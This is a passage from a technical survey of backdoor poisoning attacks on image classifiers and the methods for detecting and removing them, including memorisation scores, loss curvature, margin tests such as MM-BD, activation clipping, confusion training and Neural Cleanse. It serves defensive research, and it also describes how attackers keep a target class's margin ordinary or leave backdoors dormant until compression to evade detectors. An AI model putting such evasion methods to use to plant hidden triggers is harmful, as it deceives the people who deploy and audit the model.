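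| Image left out | Receives its training label if included | Receives it if left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single mislabelled image | 100% | under 1% | 0.99 |
| One of 250 poisoned images, attack succeeds 99% of the time | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
| One of 250 poisoned images, attack succeeds 42% of the time | 100% | 42% | 0.58 |
| The only poisoned image | 100% | under 1% | 0.99 |

These scores are inferred from the definition, not measured. They suggest that memorisation usually accompanies a failed attack, in which the network fits its poisoned images but does not respond to the trigger on new ones. A working backdoor usually doesn't require memorisation. The last row is the exception, because a network can memorise a single strong example and still acquire a backdoor from it.

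The removal experiment by Li, Xia and colleagues is good indirect evidence for the second row. Removing up to about 60% of the poisoned images, starting with those the network forgot least often, had almost no effect on the attack success rate. If removing more than half of the poisoned images barely affects the attack, leaving out a single one of them should change very little. Starting with the most frequently forgotten images weakened the attack much more, so the scores probably vary and are somewhat higher for the difficult images.

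*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) comes closest to a direct measurement. It put a trigger on 100 images of zeros, relabelled them as ones, and trained 20 models. Several methods were used to estimate how much each training image influenced the predictions for new triggered images, and all of them rated the poisoned images as more influential than the clean ones. The poisoned images could still have low memorisation scores, because these methods estimated an image's influence on other images rather than on itself. Each poisoned image may help the network learn the trigger while adding almost nothing that the other 99 do not.

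It is less clear how many examples a network needs before it stops treating them separately. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studied tiny networks that compress lists of numbers and reconstruct them. These networks represented each training example separately when they had little data, and represented the patterns that examples share when they had more. In a comment published with the article, Adam Jermyn reports that the change came when each pattern had appeared about ten times. That number may not apply to classifiers, which are a different kind of network, but Li, Koren and colleagues mention two attacks on them that succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

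Some researchers call backdoors memorisation. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024), a paper on text models, distinguishes memorising a whole training sample from memorising an element that many samples share, such as a rare word. Backdoors are the second kind, and the paper's proposed defence looks for duplicated elements instead of unusual samples. This use of the word is reasonable, but Feldman and Zhang's score measures only the first kind.

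Deleting the images with the highest memorisation scores from a training set would remove mislabelled and unusual images but keep nearly all the poison, which would then make up a slightly larger share of what is left.

### Loss curvature around training images

Even approximate memorisation scores take thousands of training runs. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) describes two kinds of substitute that need less computation. One is based on how quickly and reliably a network learns an image, and the other on the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the pixels change. If a network has fitted a mislabelled image by predicting its label only in a small region around it, the loss rises steeply on all sides and the curvature is high.

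Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure it during a single training run:

1. Take a training image x and calculate ∇L(x), the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Move every pixel up or down at random by the same small amount h, and calculate the gradient again.
3. Take the squared length of the difference, ‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖², where v is the random list of plus and minus ones.
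4. Average over several choices of v and over all the epochs.

When 1% of the training images had random wrong labels, ranking all the images by curvature separated the mislabelled ones from the rest with an AUC of 1.00 on handwritten digits, 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on CIFAR-100. With 10% wrong labels, the figures were 1.00, 0.93 and 0.84. The curvature scores had a cosine similarity with Feldman and Zhang's published scores of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Lists of mostly positive numbers have a fairly high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated, so these two figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. The link between curvature and memorisation may not hold for every kind of model. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that in image generators, average curvature indicates how much the model as a whole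 has memorised, but not which images.

Garg and colleagues tested mislabelled images, not backdoors, and it is not obvious how much curvature their method would measure around a poisoned image. Predictions around triggered images are unusually stable under noise, which suggests low curvature. But 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels, and an attacker creates similar pairs by adding triggered copies of training images with a different label. If the trigger is faint, the decision boundary has to pass close to both images in a pair, as in the three-point example. Curvature would therefore probably be low for a strong trigger and higher for a faint one.

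Li, Xia and colleagues measured curvature on a poisoned training set, but for an attacker's purposes. They used the trigger instead of random directions, comparing the gradient at a clean image with the gradient at the same image plus the trigger. Poisoning the 500 images with the lowest curvature gave a stronger backdoor than poisoning the 500 with the highest. Randomly chosen images worked better than either group, which they attribute to greater variety. They did not compare poisoned images with clean ones, so their results do not show whether curvature could identify poisoned images.

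Other researchers have looked at curvature in the model as a whole. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, argue that a trigger changes the loss a great deal with a small change to the image, so the loss must curve strongly in the trigger's direction. If the slope at the clean image is close to zero, and the trigger changes m pixels by α each and the loss by δL, the curvature in that direction is

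2δL/(α²m)

In a linear classifier of handwritten digits, poisoning raised the loss's largest curvature with respect to the pixels far more than its largest curvature with respect to the weights. However, the formula treats the trigger as a small change to the image, and a bright patch can be a large one. The loss may be almost flat near the clean image and start to rise only halfway to the triggered one.

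Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, worked out when the sign should be absent. The analysis uses kernel regression, which predicts the score of an image from its similarity to the training images and behaves like a very wide network. If Δf is the change in the score of a triggered image due to the poison, the added curvature is

Λ = R·(Δf)²

where R depends on how similar the triggered image is to the poisoned training images. Because of the square, an attack with a tenth of the effect leaves a hundredth of the curvature, so a weak backdoor can work before it becomes visible.

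R can also be close to zero. For a common measure of similarity, R = r²/ℓ⁴, where r is the distance from the triggered image to the poisoned ones and ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. Moving the image from r = ℓ to r = 0.1ℓ makes the attack's effect 1.6 times larger and the curvature 37 times smaller. When triggered images closely resemble the poisoned ones, the score is near its peak, where the attack is strongest and the slope is almost zero. This fits the low noise entropy around triggered images, and it means the most reliable backdoors may leave the least curvature.

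Granziol then trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an L-shaped patch as the trigger, and measured how much the direction of greatest curvature overlapped with it. As the poisoning rate increased, the attack began to work before the overlap appeared. At some settings the overlap later fell sharply while the attack kept working. Where the overlap was strong, the direction drawn as an image showed a noisy version of the patch. An examiner with the weights and some clean images could therefore look for a patch in that direction without knowing the trigger, but not finding one is little evidence that the model is clean. Granziol supports the kernel theory by showing that training moves the features of triggered images close to those of the target class, but does not measure whether they are close enough for the curvature to vanish.

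Engineers are more used to curvature with respect to the weights, usually called sharpness, because networks in sharp regions of the loss often generalise worse. Studies disagree on whether backdoors increase it. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the loss of backdoored models as much sharper than that of clean ones, while Granziol and Flynn found hardly any difference. In *BackdoorBench*, sharpness depended on the trigger. For several fixed patterns, the loss was flatter on triggered images than on clean ones. It was very sharp for warps and other triggers that change with the image, and also sharp for the BadNets patch, although that patch is fixed. Given these results, an examiner who does not know the trigger could not interpret a sharpness value.

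### The adversarial-example test

*Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) presents a way to check whether researchers have overfitted their models to a public test set, without collecting a second one. The method alters images to cause mistakes, producing adversarial examples, and then corrects for the alterations.

The test tries shifts of up to five pixels on each image that the network classifies correctly. If the network misclassifies any shifted version, the test replaces the original with the version misclassified most confidently. Images that were already misclassified stay as they are. Each mistake then counts with weight 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of neighbouring positions that the test would have moved to that same image.

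Suppose a photograph can appear in five equally likely positions, and the network misclassifies only one of them. The true error rate is 20%. Whichever position is in the test set, the procedure finds the misclassified one and gives it weight 1/(1 + 4), so the weighted error is also 20%. Now suppose someone has tuned the network on a test set that contains the photograph in one of the other four positions. The ordinary error on that image is zero, but the weighted error is still 20%. If the two error rates differ over the whole set by more than chance would explain, the network and the image set are not independent.

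When run on 1,271,167 ImageNet training images, the overfitting test detected with 99.9994% confidence that a standard network had been trained on them. It did not detect overfitting to the ImageNet test set (p = 0.96), but this is weak evidence that there was none, because it also failed to detect overfitting on samples of training images as small as the test set.

Werpachowski and colleagues ran the test only on networks without backdoors. On clean images, a backdoored network should give the same result, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels does not add a trigger. Running the test on the poisoned training set would change the result little. A shift might move a patch so that the network stops responding to it and predicts the image's true class, which would count as a mistake. But each such mistake has a weight of at most one half, so 250 poisoned images among 50,000 could raise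 the weighted error by at most 0.25 percentage points.

The test also assumes that a shifted image is as likely as the original, which is reasonable for ordinary photographs but not for collections in which the object is always centred. Werpachowski and colleagues therefore exclude handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the two image sets used in most backdoor experiments.

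## Unusually large margins as a shared sign

Standard overfitting checks mostly miss a working backdoor, yet one group of researchers at Pennsylvania State University calls backdoors a form of overfitting. Their evidence is that the target class in a backdoored network can usually reach a much larger margin than any other class. An examiner can measure this without knowing the trigger.

The backdoor with three points has the same property. If the score for class − is set to zero, the score for class + is also its margin. Before the poisoning, this score is x₁, so neither class can reach a margin above 1 on images with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and a. After the poisoning, the score is x₁ + (2/a)x₂. On the same images, the largest margin for class + is then 3, at (1, a), where the image has both the content of class + and the trigger. The largest margin for class − is still 1.

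Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, give a more general argument. Suppose a linear classifier gets every training image right by a margin of at least τ. A clean image of class s must score at least τ higher for s than for the target class t, and the same image with the trigger must score at least τ higher for t than for s. The trigger alone must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ. This sets a minimum for the trigger's effect but no maximum for the margins of ordinary classes, so it does not prove that the target class will have an unusually large margin.

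According to Wang, Xiang and colleagues, a deep network overfits the trigger because the trigger stays the same while photographs of a class vary. This overfitting raises the target class's score and lowers all the others. They took a backdoored network whose target class was "deer" and searched for an image with the highest possible deer score, then ran the same search on a clean network. The other classes scored much lower in the backdoored network than in the clean one.

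### The maximum-margin test

The MM-BD test requires the network's weights but no images:

1. Choose a class c and start from an image of random pixels.
2. Change the pixels in small steps that increase the margin of c, which is F_c(x) minus the highest other score. Keep every pixel within its normal range.
3. Stop when the margin hardly grows any more. Repeat from 30 random starting images and keep the largest margin found, r_c.
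4. Do this for all K classes, then set aside the largest result, r_max.
5. Fit a Gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, to the other K − 1 results.
6. Calculate p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1), where H(r) is the share of the fitted distribution below r.

This p-value is the probability that the largest of K − 1 draws from the fitted distribution would exceed r_max. A value below 0.05 counts as detecting a backdoor, and the class with the largest margin is taken to be the target. With ten classes, r_max has to lie above 99.4% of the fitted distribution, and nine margins are few for estimating such an extreme percentile.

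The table gives detection rates for CIFAR-10, with 30 networks for each attack. A detection counts only if the test also identifies the right target class.

| Trigger | Works on one class | Works on all other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Faint checkerboard over the whole image | 87% | 90% |
| One altered pixel | 83% | 100% |
| Patch of random noise | 90% | 100% |
| Patch of a single colour | 77% | 100% |
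| Blended patch | 87% | 100% |

The test also raised a false alarm for 13% of the clean networks, well above the 5% that the threshold should allow. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but cut average detection from 91% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, where 99 classes are available for the fit, the test raised no false alarms but found only six of ten checkerboard backdoors.

The test also found all ten WaNet warps and eight of ten backdoors whose trigger differs from image to image. For a clean-label attack, detection fell with the attack success rate, from ten out of ten at 94% to six at 65% and one at 11%.

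Most of these attacks used more poisoned images than necessary. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) repeated the test with the lowest poisoning rates that still gave a high attack success rate. For triggers that work on one class of CIFAR-10, the test detected 66% of the patches, 32% of the checkerboards and none of the warps. Detection fell further, to 40% for the patch, when the attacker also put the trigger on some images from the remaining classes and left their labels correct. This teaches the network to ignore the trigger on those classes.

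### Limiting margins by clipping activations

If a backdoor depends on an inflated margin, limiting the margin should disable it. In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023) limit the margin by clipping activations, the outputs of the neurons inside the network. A common type of neuron has no upper limit on its output, so a trigger can produce a very large signal. Clipping leaves the weights unchanged and replaces an output h with min(h, z), where z is a limit chosen for that neuron or group of neurons.

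Choosing the limits takes a small balanced set of clean images, 50 per class for CIFAR-10. Write F for the original scores, F̄ for the scores after clipping, and M for the average of the large margins that a search can still find in the clipped network. To remove a backdoor, Wang, Miller and Kesidis choose the limits that minimise

average of [F̄_c(x) − F_c(x)]² + λM

over the clean images x and all classes c. The first term keeps the scores on clean images as they were, and the second, with weight λ, pushes down the largest margins. To repair ordinary overfitting, they minimise

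average of loss(F̄(x), y) + λM

where y is the correct label. The first term now rewards correct classification, so the scores on clean images are free to change.

The attack success rates below are for CIFAR-10. The last column is for a variant that runs the original and clipped networks side by side. If their predictions differ, or their confidence differs by an unusual amount, the variant treats the image as triggered and corrects the prediction.

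| Attack | No repair | Clipped network | Both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint checkerboard | 99.3% | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| BadNets patch | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended patch | 95.1% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| WaNet warp | 96.3% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Image-specific trigger | 94.3% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Clean-label | 94.1% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

With the variant, the remaining attack success rate never exceeded 3.37%. On a network with no backdoor, the variant lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 89.0%.

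The checkerboard pattern resisted clipping on its own. It brightens every other pixel by only 3 steps out of 255, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that it raises the activations of many neurons slightly rather than those of a few neurons a lot. Limiting each neuron's activation therefore reduces the effect only a little, and the small increases still add up to a large margin that MM-BD can often detect.

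### Repairing imbalance and over-training

A network trained on many more trucks than frogs tends to predict "truck" too often. Wang, Miller and Kesidis consider this overfitting to the common classes. They trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, and measured accuracy on a balanced test set. When class sizes fell gradually, the second objective raised accuracy from 73.4% to 81.0%. When half the classes were common and half were rare, it raised accuracy from 67.9% to 77.4%. The gains were about 2 points or less when the ratio was 10 to 1. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 2 points in the one case where the rare classes had five images each, because clipping cannot add features the network never learned.

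Most of these gains came from adjusting the limits on a small balanced set, so they are weaker evidence about margins than they seem. When the researchers set λ to zero, which removes the margin term, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 80.1%, compared with 80.8% at the best setting tested. The margin term mainly moved some accuracy from the most common class to the rarest.

The over-training result is also not a clear case of overfitting. Training for 1,000 epochs instead of 200 raised test accuracy from 73.4% to 75.1%, which overfitting doesn't normally do, though accuracy fell on the two rarest classes. Clipping then raised overall accuracy to 82.8%.

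Wang, Miller and Kesidis distinguish the two problems by accuracy. They write that imbalance and over-training significantly reduce accuracy on new images, while a successful backdoor does not, since a user would probably discard an inaccurate network. The repairs therefore need different objectives. Repairing a backdoored network should preserve its scores on clean images, whereas repairing an imbalanced network means changing them. When they applied the backdoor objective to the imbalanced network with 73.4% accuracy, its accuracy fell to 72.6%. For a user who does not know the cause, they suggest running both repairs in parallel, but leave this to future work.

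### What a comparison between classes can confuse

MM-BD compares the classes of one network with each other, so uniform overconfidence does not look like a backdoor. If training makes the network equally overconfident about every class, all the margins grow together, the fitted distribution stretches with them, and p stays the same. Another cause can be mistaken for a backdoor only if it increases the margins of some classes more than others.

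Class imbalance can also give a clean network an unusually large margin. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained clean networks with 1,000 images in each of nine classes and a growing number of trucks. The test raised false alarms only when the surplus of trucks was severe. The researchers suspect that imbalance also explains the 10% false-alarm rate on traffic signs, a set with very uneven class sizes. Poisoning creates some imbalance too, because it adds images to the target class, but the test does not depend on that imbalance to detect an attack. When a poisoned training set had exactly 4,000 images per class, the test still detected the poisoning (p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷).

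*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the results of a related detector, for networks that communicate in pulses, do not change as imbalance increases. *RPP* (2026) avoids comparing classes by measuring how stable the prediction is for each training image, but this requires the training set.

A class can also have a large margin because it looks unlike all the others. This can cause a false alarm in a clean network and hide the target class in a backdoored one. Suppose nine of ten classes have margins that average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the target class has a margin of 20. The p-value is about 0.0003. If one of the nine clean classes is distinctive enough to reach 20 too, the fitted distribution becomes much wider, p rises to about 0.1, and the test misses the backdoor. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target,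 so there are no ordinary margins to compare with. Using margins from clean networks of the same type solves that problem, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues used them to separate target classes from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis remove the part of the margin that comes from a class's own appearance. They use ten clean images per class to find which internal features identify the class, then penalise the search for using them. In the three-point example, holding x₁ at zero lowers the largest margins from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0, leaving only the trigger's contribution. On CIFAR-10, the correction cut false alarms from 14% to 4% and raised detection of the one-class patch at the lowest poisoning rate from 66% to 96%. Detection of warps rose only from zero to 20%. *CSO-LLM* (2026) applies the same correction and a similar p-value to language models.

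A large margin would not prove poisoning even if the test corrected perfectly for appearance and imbalance. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a clean network while also rewarding it for a large margin on trucks. Its accuracy was an ordinary 91.4%, but the test flagged it as poisoned with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, far lower than for the poisoned network with balanced classes. Nobody would train a network this way by accident, but someone might do it to discredit the test.

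An attacker who controls the training can also keep the target class's margin ordinary, which an attacker who can only alter training images cannot do. In the strongest version that Wang, Xiang and colleagues tried, training reduced the target class's largest margin while increasing the other classes' margins. The backdoor still worked on 96.0% of images, and the p-value was 0.34. Clean accuracy fell to 88.8%, about three points below that of their clean networks, and one pass through the data took almost 11 hours.

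### Widening the gap on clean images

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to use margins to remove a backdoor. Whereas clipping lowers the largest margin that the target class can reach on any image, Logit-Margin Repulsion makes the target class lose by more on clean images of other classes. The trigger then has to shift the logits (the raw scores a network gives to the classes) further to make the target class win.

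The method first finds the target class. It trains the network to misclassify a few clean images until accuracy is close to chance, then picks the class with the highest average log-probability. The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* reports that this identified the correct class in every attacked network. But some class always has the highest average, even in a clean network, so an examiner cannot use this step to determine whether there is a backdoor.

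Next, the method retrains the network until the suspect class c scores at least m₁ below the best other class on clean images that do not belong to c. If adding the trigger raises the margin of c by at most β, then on any such image

margin of c with the trigger ≤ −m₁ + β

and the trigger fails whenever m₁ is at least β. An examiner cannot calculate β without the trigger, so Yang, Xu and colleagues settled on m₁ = 3 by experiment. Finally, they cut the connections into the last layer whose weights for class c changed most, and retrain briefly to recover accuracy.

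Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 96.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.0%. In a further experiment, requiring a larger gap weakened the backdoor more. The learning rate was so low that a patch backdoor still succeeded 92.7% of the time after ordinary retraining. Requiring a gap of 1 reduced this to 69.6%, and a gap of 10 reduced it to 4.8%.

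They also tested backdoors that stay dormant until the user compresses the network. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.4% of images at first and on almost 100% after the user pruned half the network. Repairing the network before pruning kept the rate at 1.5%. A margin test before compression might well have found nothing, because the uncompressed network behaves much like a clean one.

### Two meanings of overfitting

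Wang, Xiang and colleagues call a backdoor overfitting, while Grosse and colleagues call it underfitting. Their measurements are compatible because they define overfitting differently. Grosse and colleagues say a network overfits around an image if slight noise changes its prediction. Wang, Xiang and colleagues say it overfits a pattern if the pattern gives one class an abnormally large margin. A trigger that adds a lot to the target class's score increases the margin and also keeps slight noise from changing the prediction. A stronger response to the trigger therefore counts as more overfitting under Wang, Xiang and colleagues' definition and less under Grosse and colleagues'.

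Neither is the usual definition of overfitting, which concerns performance on new data. The clean network with the inflated truck margin was about as accurate on new images as its ordinary counterparts, so a large margin does not imply overfitting in that sense. "Overconfidence" would better describe what MM-BD measures, and Wang, Miller and Kesidis nearly say so when they explain gross overfitting as "too-confident predictions".

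## Tests built to find backdoors

An unusually large margin can come from a backdoor, uneven class sizes or a class that looks unlike the others. Researchers have therefore designed tests for traces more specific to a trigger. The tests available to an examiner depend on whether they have the training set, only the finished model, or only the images that reach a model in use.

### Poisoned images in feature space

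When the trigger is a patch or an overlay, most poisoned images form their own cluster in the backdoored network's feature space, as He and colleagues found. Two methods from 2018 search the training set for such a cluster. In both, the examiner trains a network on the suspect data and records each training image's features just before the last layer. The examiner then checks one labelled class at a time, because the attacker's label places poisoned images in the target class alongside genuine ones.

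Spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry, has four steps for each class:

1. Subtract the class's average feature vector from the feature vector of each image.
2. Find the direction u in which the remaining vectors vary most. This is the top singular direction of the matrix that has those vectors as its rows.
3. Give each image a score, the square of its component along u.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores and retrain. The examiner has to assume a maximum number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that many.

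This works when the poisoned images add enough variance to determine the top direction, u. Let q be the poisoned share of a class and D the distance between the average features of its poisoned and clean images. Mixing the two groups adds a variance of q(1 − q)D² along the line between those averages. Suppose D is 10, and the clean images have a variance of 1 in that direction and up to 3 in others. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the total variance along the line is 5.75, so u points from the clean images to the poisoned ones. If only 0.5% is poisoned, the total is 1.5. In that case u reflects some ordinary difference between clean images, and the poisoned ones do not stand out.

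Activation clustering, by Chen and colleagues, uses k-means to split each class's features into two groups. K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the examiner has to judge whether the split is meaningful. A group that is much smaller than the other and well separated from it suggests poisoning.

Both methods assume that the network represents poisoned images differently from the clean images of the target class. An attacker can reduce this difference by also adding the trigger to some correctly labeled images, so that the trigger alone no longer determines the label.

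### Confusion training

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, do not rely on the attacker's data to produce a separate cluster. They train a network that can learn the trigger but not much else. Their method, confusion training, also requires a small set of clean images, 2,000 in the main experiments:

1. Train a network on the suspect set in the usual way.
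2. Continue training on batches from the suspect set, each paired with a batch of clean images that have random wrong labels.
3. Discard the suspect images with the highest loss and repeat the process on the rest, so that poisoned images make up a growing share.
4. Flag every image in the original set whose label the final network still predicts.

The loss in step 2 is

[loss(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · loss(mislabelled batch)] / λ

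with λ above 2, so the mislabelled images have more influence. They teach the network that a frog's appearance has nothing to do with the label "frog". But none of them carries the trigger, so the link between the trigger and the target class survives.

If the wrong labels stayed the same, the network could memorise both sets of images, and step 4 would flag the whole training set. To prevent this, Qi and colleagues draw new wrong labels at every step.

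The comparison used poisoning rates chosen to be as low as possible while each attack still worked. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each method found in CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The last row gives the share of images that each method flagged in an unpoisoned set.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
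| Blended overlay | 91.8% | 65.6% | 100% |
| Patch optimised on a network | 18.0% | 0% | 100% |
| WaNet warp | 87.2% | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| Clean-label | 58.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Patch, with some labels left correct | 1.1% | 0% | 96.0% |
| No poison: clean images flagged | 15.0% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

Activation clustering tends to find nearly all of the poisoned images or none of them, because it keeps or rejects a whole group of images at once. For the overlay, it found an average of 65.6% of them, with a standard deviation of 46 points, which fits two runs that found about 98% and one that found none.

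Finding only a fraction of the poisoned images does little to clean the data. After spectral signatures had removed 18% of the images with the optimised patch, a network trained on the rest still had an attack success rate of 99.8%. Finding 18% is also not enough to prove that somebody poisoned the set, because the method flagged 4.5% of the clean images too. If 0.3% of the 50,000 images were poisoned, an examiner would have to pick out 27 poisoned images from more than 2,200 clean ones.

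Confusion training found at least 94% of the poisoned images in each of these attacks, on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. On ImageNet, it found at least 99.5% for three attacks and flagged 0.1% of the clean images. The method assumes that a network can still learn the trigger once the ordinary patterns are gone. The share found fell to 86.6% in an all-to-all attack, where the attacker's label depends on what the image shows. The method gave stable results with a ResNet-18 but often failed with a VGG-16 or a DenseNet-121, which Qi and colleagues attribute to those networks being harder to train.

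All three methods examine the data through a network that the examiner trains, so they do not directly test whether the suspect model has overfitted. They also flag images in clean sets. Spectral signatures flagged 15% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and 39% of the unpoisoned traffic signs, with no variation between runs, as expected of a fixed quota. Confusion training flagged 2.2% of CIFAR-10, or about 1,100 images. As with Anti-Backdoor Learning, the examiner therefore still has to check whether the flagged images share a label and a pattern. The methods could also flag mislabelled images that a network has memorised, though these should not all point in one direction in feature space as triggered images do. Qi and colleagues did not change the labels in their unpoisoned sets, so their results do not show how the methods treat an unpoisoned set with many wrong labels.

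### Neural Cleanse

An examiner who has only the finished model can search for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, measures the smallest change that makes the model assign images of every other class to a given class t. If t is the target of a backdoor, the trigger acts as a shortcut between classes, so this change should be much smaller than for an ordinary class.

The change consists of a mask m and a pattern p. For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0, which leaves the pixel as it was, and 1, which replaces it with the pattern:

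x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

For every class t in turn, the examiner starts from a random mask and pattern and adjusts both in small steps to minimise

average of loss(F(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images x. The first term falls as the network assigns more of the changed images to t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, multiplied by a weight λ. Without this penalty, the search could cover every image with a complete picture of class t, which would succeed on any good classifier. The pattern has no penalty, so a bright patch costs no more than a dim one of the same size.

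*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses 300 steps per class, a weight of 0.02 on the size of the mask, and a much smaller weight on its roughness to discourage scattered pixels. The search stops early if the network's average confidence in t reaches 99%.

The result is one mask size per class. Suppose a ten-class model gives these:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
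| Mask size | 92 | 85 | 104 | 78 | 98 | 88 | 14 | 110 | 95 | 81 |
| Distance from the median | 2 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 76 | 20 | 5 | 9 |

The median size is 90. The median of the distances in the bottom row, called the median absolute deviation, is 8.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 12.6, an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of class 6 is its distance from the median divided by this estimate, or 76/12.6 = 6.0. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when the smallest mask has an index above 2, so here it would identify class 6 as the target. It would not flag class 7, whose mask is unusually large, because it looks only for unusually small masks.

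Medians matter here because an outlier barely affects them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, class 6 would score only 2.6, because its own small mask would inflate the standard deviation.

*BELT* (2023) overstates the evidence in claiming that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. If the mask sizes of a clean model were independent and followed that distribution, at least one of ten classes would have an index above 2 in about 21% of clean models, and at least one of 43 classes in about 63%. In the example, class 6 would still have an index of 2.2 if its mask size were 62, two thirds of the median. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that a threshold of 2 sometimes gives very high false-alarm rates. MM-BD avoids this particular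 problem because its p-value accounts for the number of classes.

Neural Cleanse assumes a small, fixed trigger that works on images of every class and sends them to one target, or at most a few. Like MM-BD, it has no ordinary classes to compare with in an all-to-all attack. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes a similar search for each pair of classes, with a threshold of 7. This search detected every backdoored pair except in the all-to-all patch attack and the two warping attacks. For warps, the reconstructed patterns were small whether or not the pair had a backdoor, so their size could not be used to tell the pairs apart.

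*Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that the search may also settle on a poor solution and miss the kind of patch it was designed to find, or find an almost perfect pattern for a class nobody has poisoned. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, extended the search to real objects. They reconstructed a raw pattern, then looked through pictures of hats, sunglasses and other accessories for the closest match. At a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks, the test also flagged five of ten clean ones.

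The result for a clean but overfitted model should depend on whether all classes are overfitted equally. A contorted boundary lies close to many images, but in a different direction for each. Neural Cleanse needs one pattern that works for all of them, so the masks might shrink only a little. If they all shrank in proportion, the index would not change, just as MM-BD's p-value does not change when all the margins grow together. If one class's mask shrank much more than the rest, the test could raise a false alarm. These predictions come from the formula, not from an experiment. Raj and colleagues, for instance, do not say whether the clean networks they wrongly flagged were overfitted.

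### Reading the last layers

Searching for a trigger one class at a time is slow. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) say in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days to check a network with 250 classes. Newer detectors save time by examining only the end of the network, where the features become class scores.

Let f(x) be the features of an image and δ the change that the trigger makes to them. The last layer gives class i the score wᵢ·f(x) + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ a constant called the bias. For the target class t to beat class j by at least Δ on a triggered image,

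(w_t − w_j)·f(x) + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ

On an image of class j, the first term normally favours j, so the other two have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this by making w_t longer, by turning it towards δ, or by raising the bias b_t. Yu, Fang and colleagues found that which of these happened depended on the attack and the type of network. A detector that looks only at the average weight of each class will therefore work on only some networks.

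The detector DFBScanner calculates up to 62 statistics for each class from the last layer alone, such as the length of the class's weight vector, its bias, and the angle between its weights and those of other classes. It averages them into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list from clean networks of the same type. If the lists differ too much, DFBScanner reports a backdoor and names the class with the highest score as the target. The test takes about a millisecond and requires no images.

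HTell, from many of the same researchers, tests a network's last layers. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) feed these layers random numbers in place of features and record the average probability of each class. They assume that a backdoor enlarges the target class's region in feature space, so random points fall into it more often. (Model X-ray tests for a similar effect in image space.) If the probability were spread evenly over ten classes, each would get 0.10. For one group of ten-class networks, HTell reports a backdoor if any class averages more than 0.179.

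BARBIE (2025) also works on the later layers, but it searches for its inputs step by step. It measures how strongly the classes compete for those inputs, assuming that a backdoor leaves the features of clean and triggered images separate. It detects whether a network has a backdoor but does not identify the target class.

The table combines results from the two 2026 papers. The first figure is the share of backdoored networks detected, and the second is the share of clean networks wrongly flagged. The results for BARBIE and HTell come from a slightly larger collection than the others.

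| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 52.8% / 18.2% | 54.2% / 12.8% | 69.6% / 15.9% |
| MM-BD | 33.3% / 28.8% | 41.1% / 17.9% | 34.3% / 15.9% |
| BARBIE | 86.2% / 62.3% | 86.7% / 61.5% | 92.1% / 68.2% |
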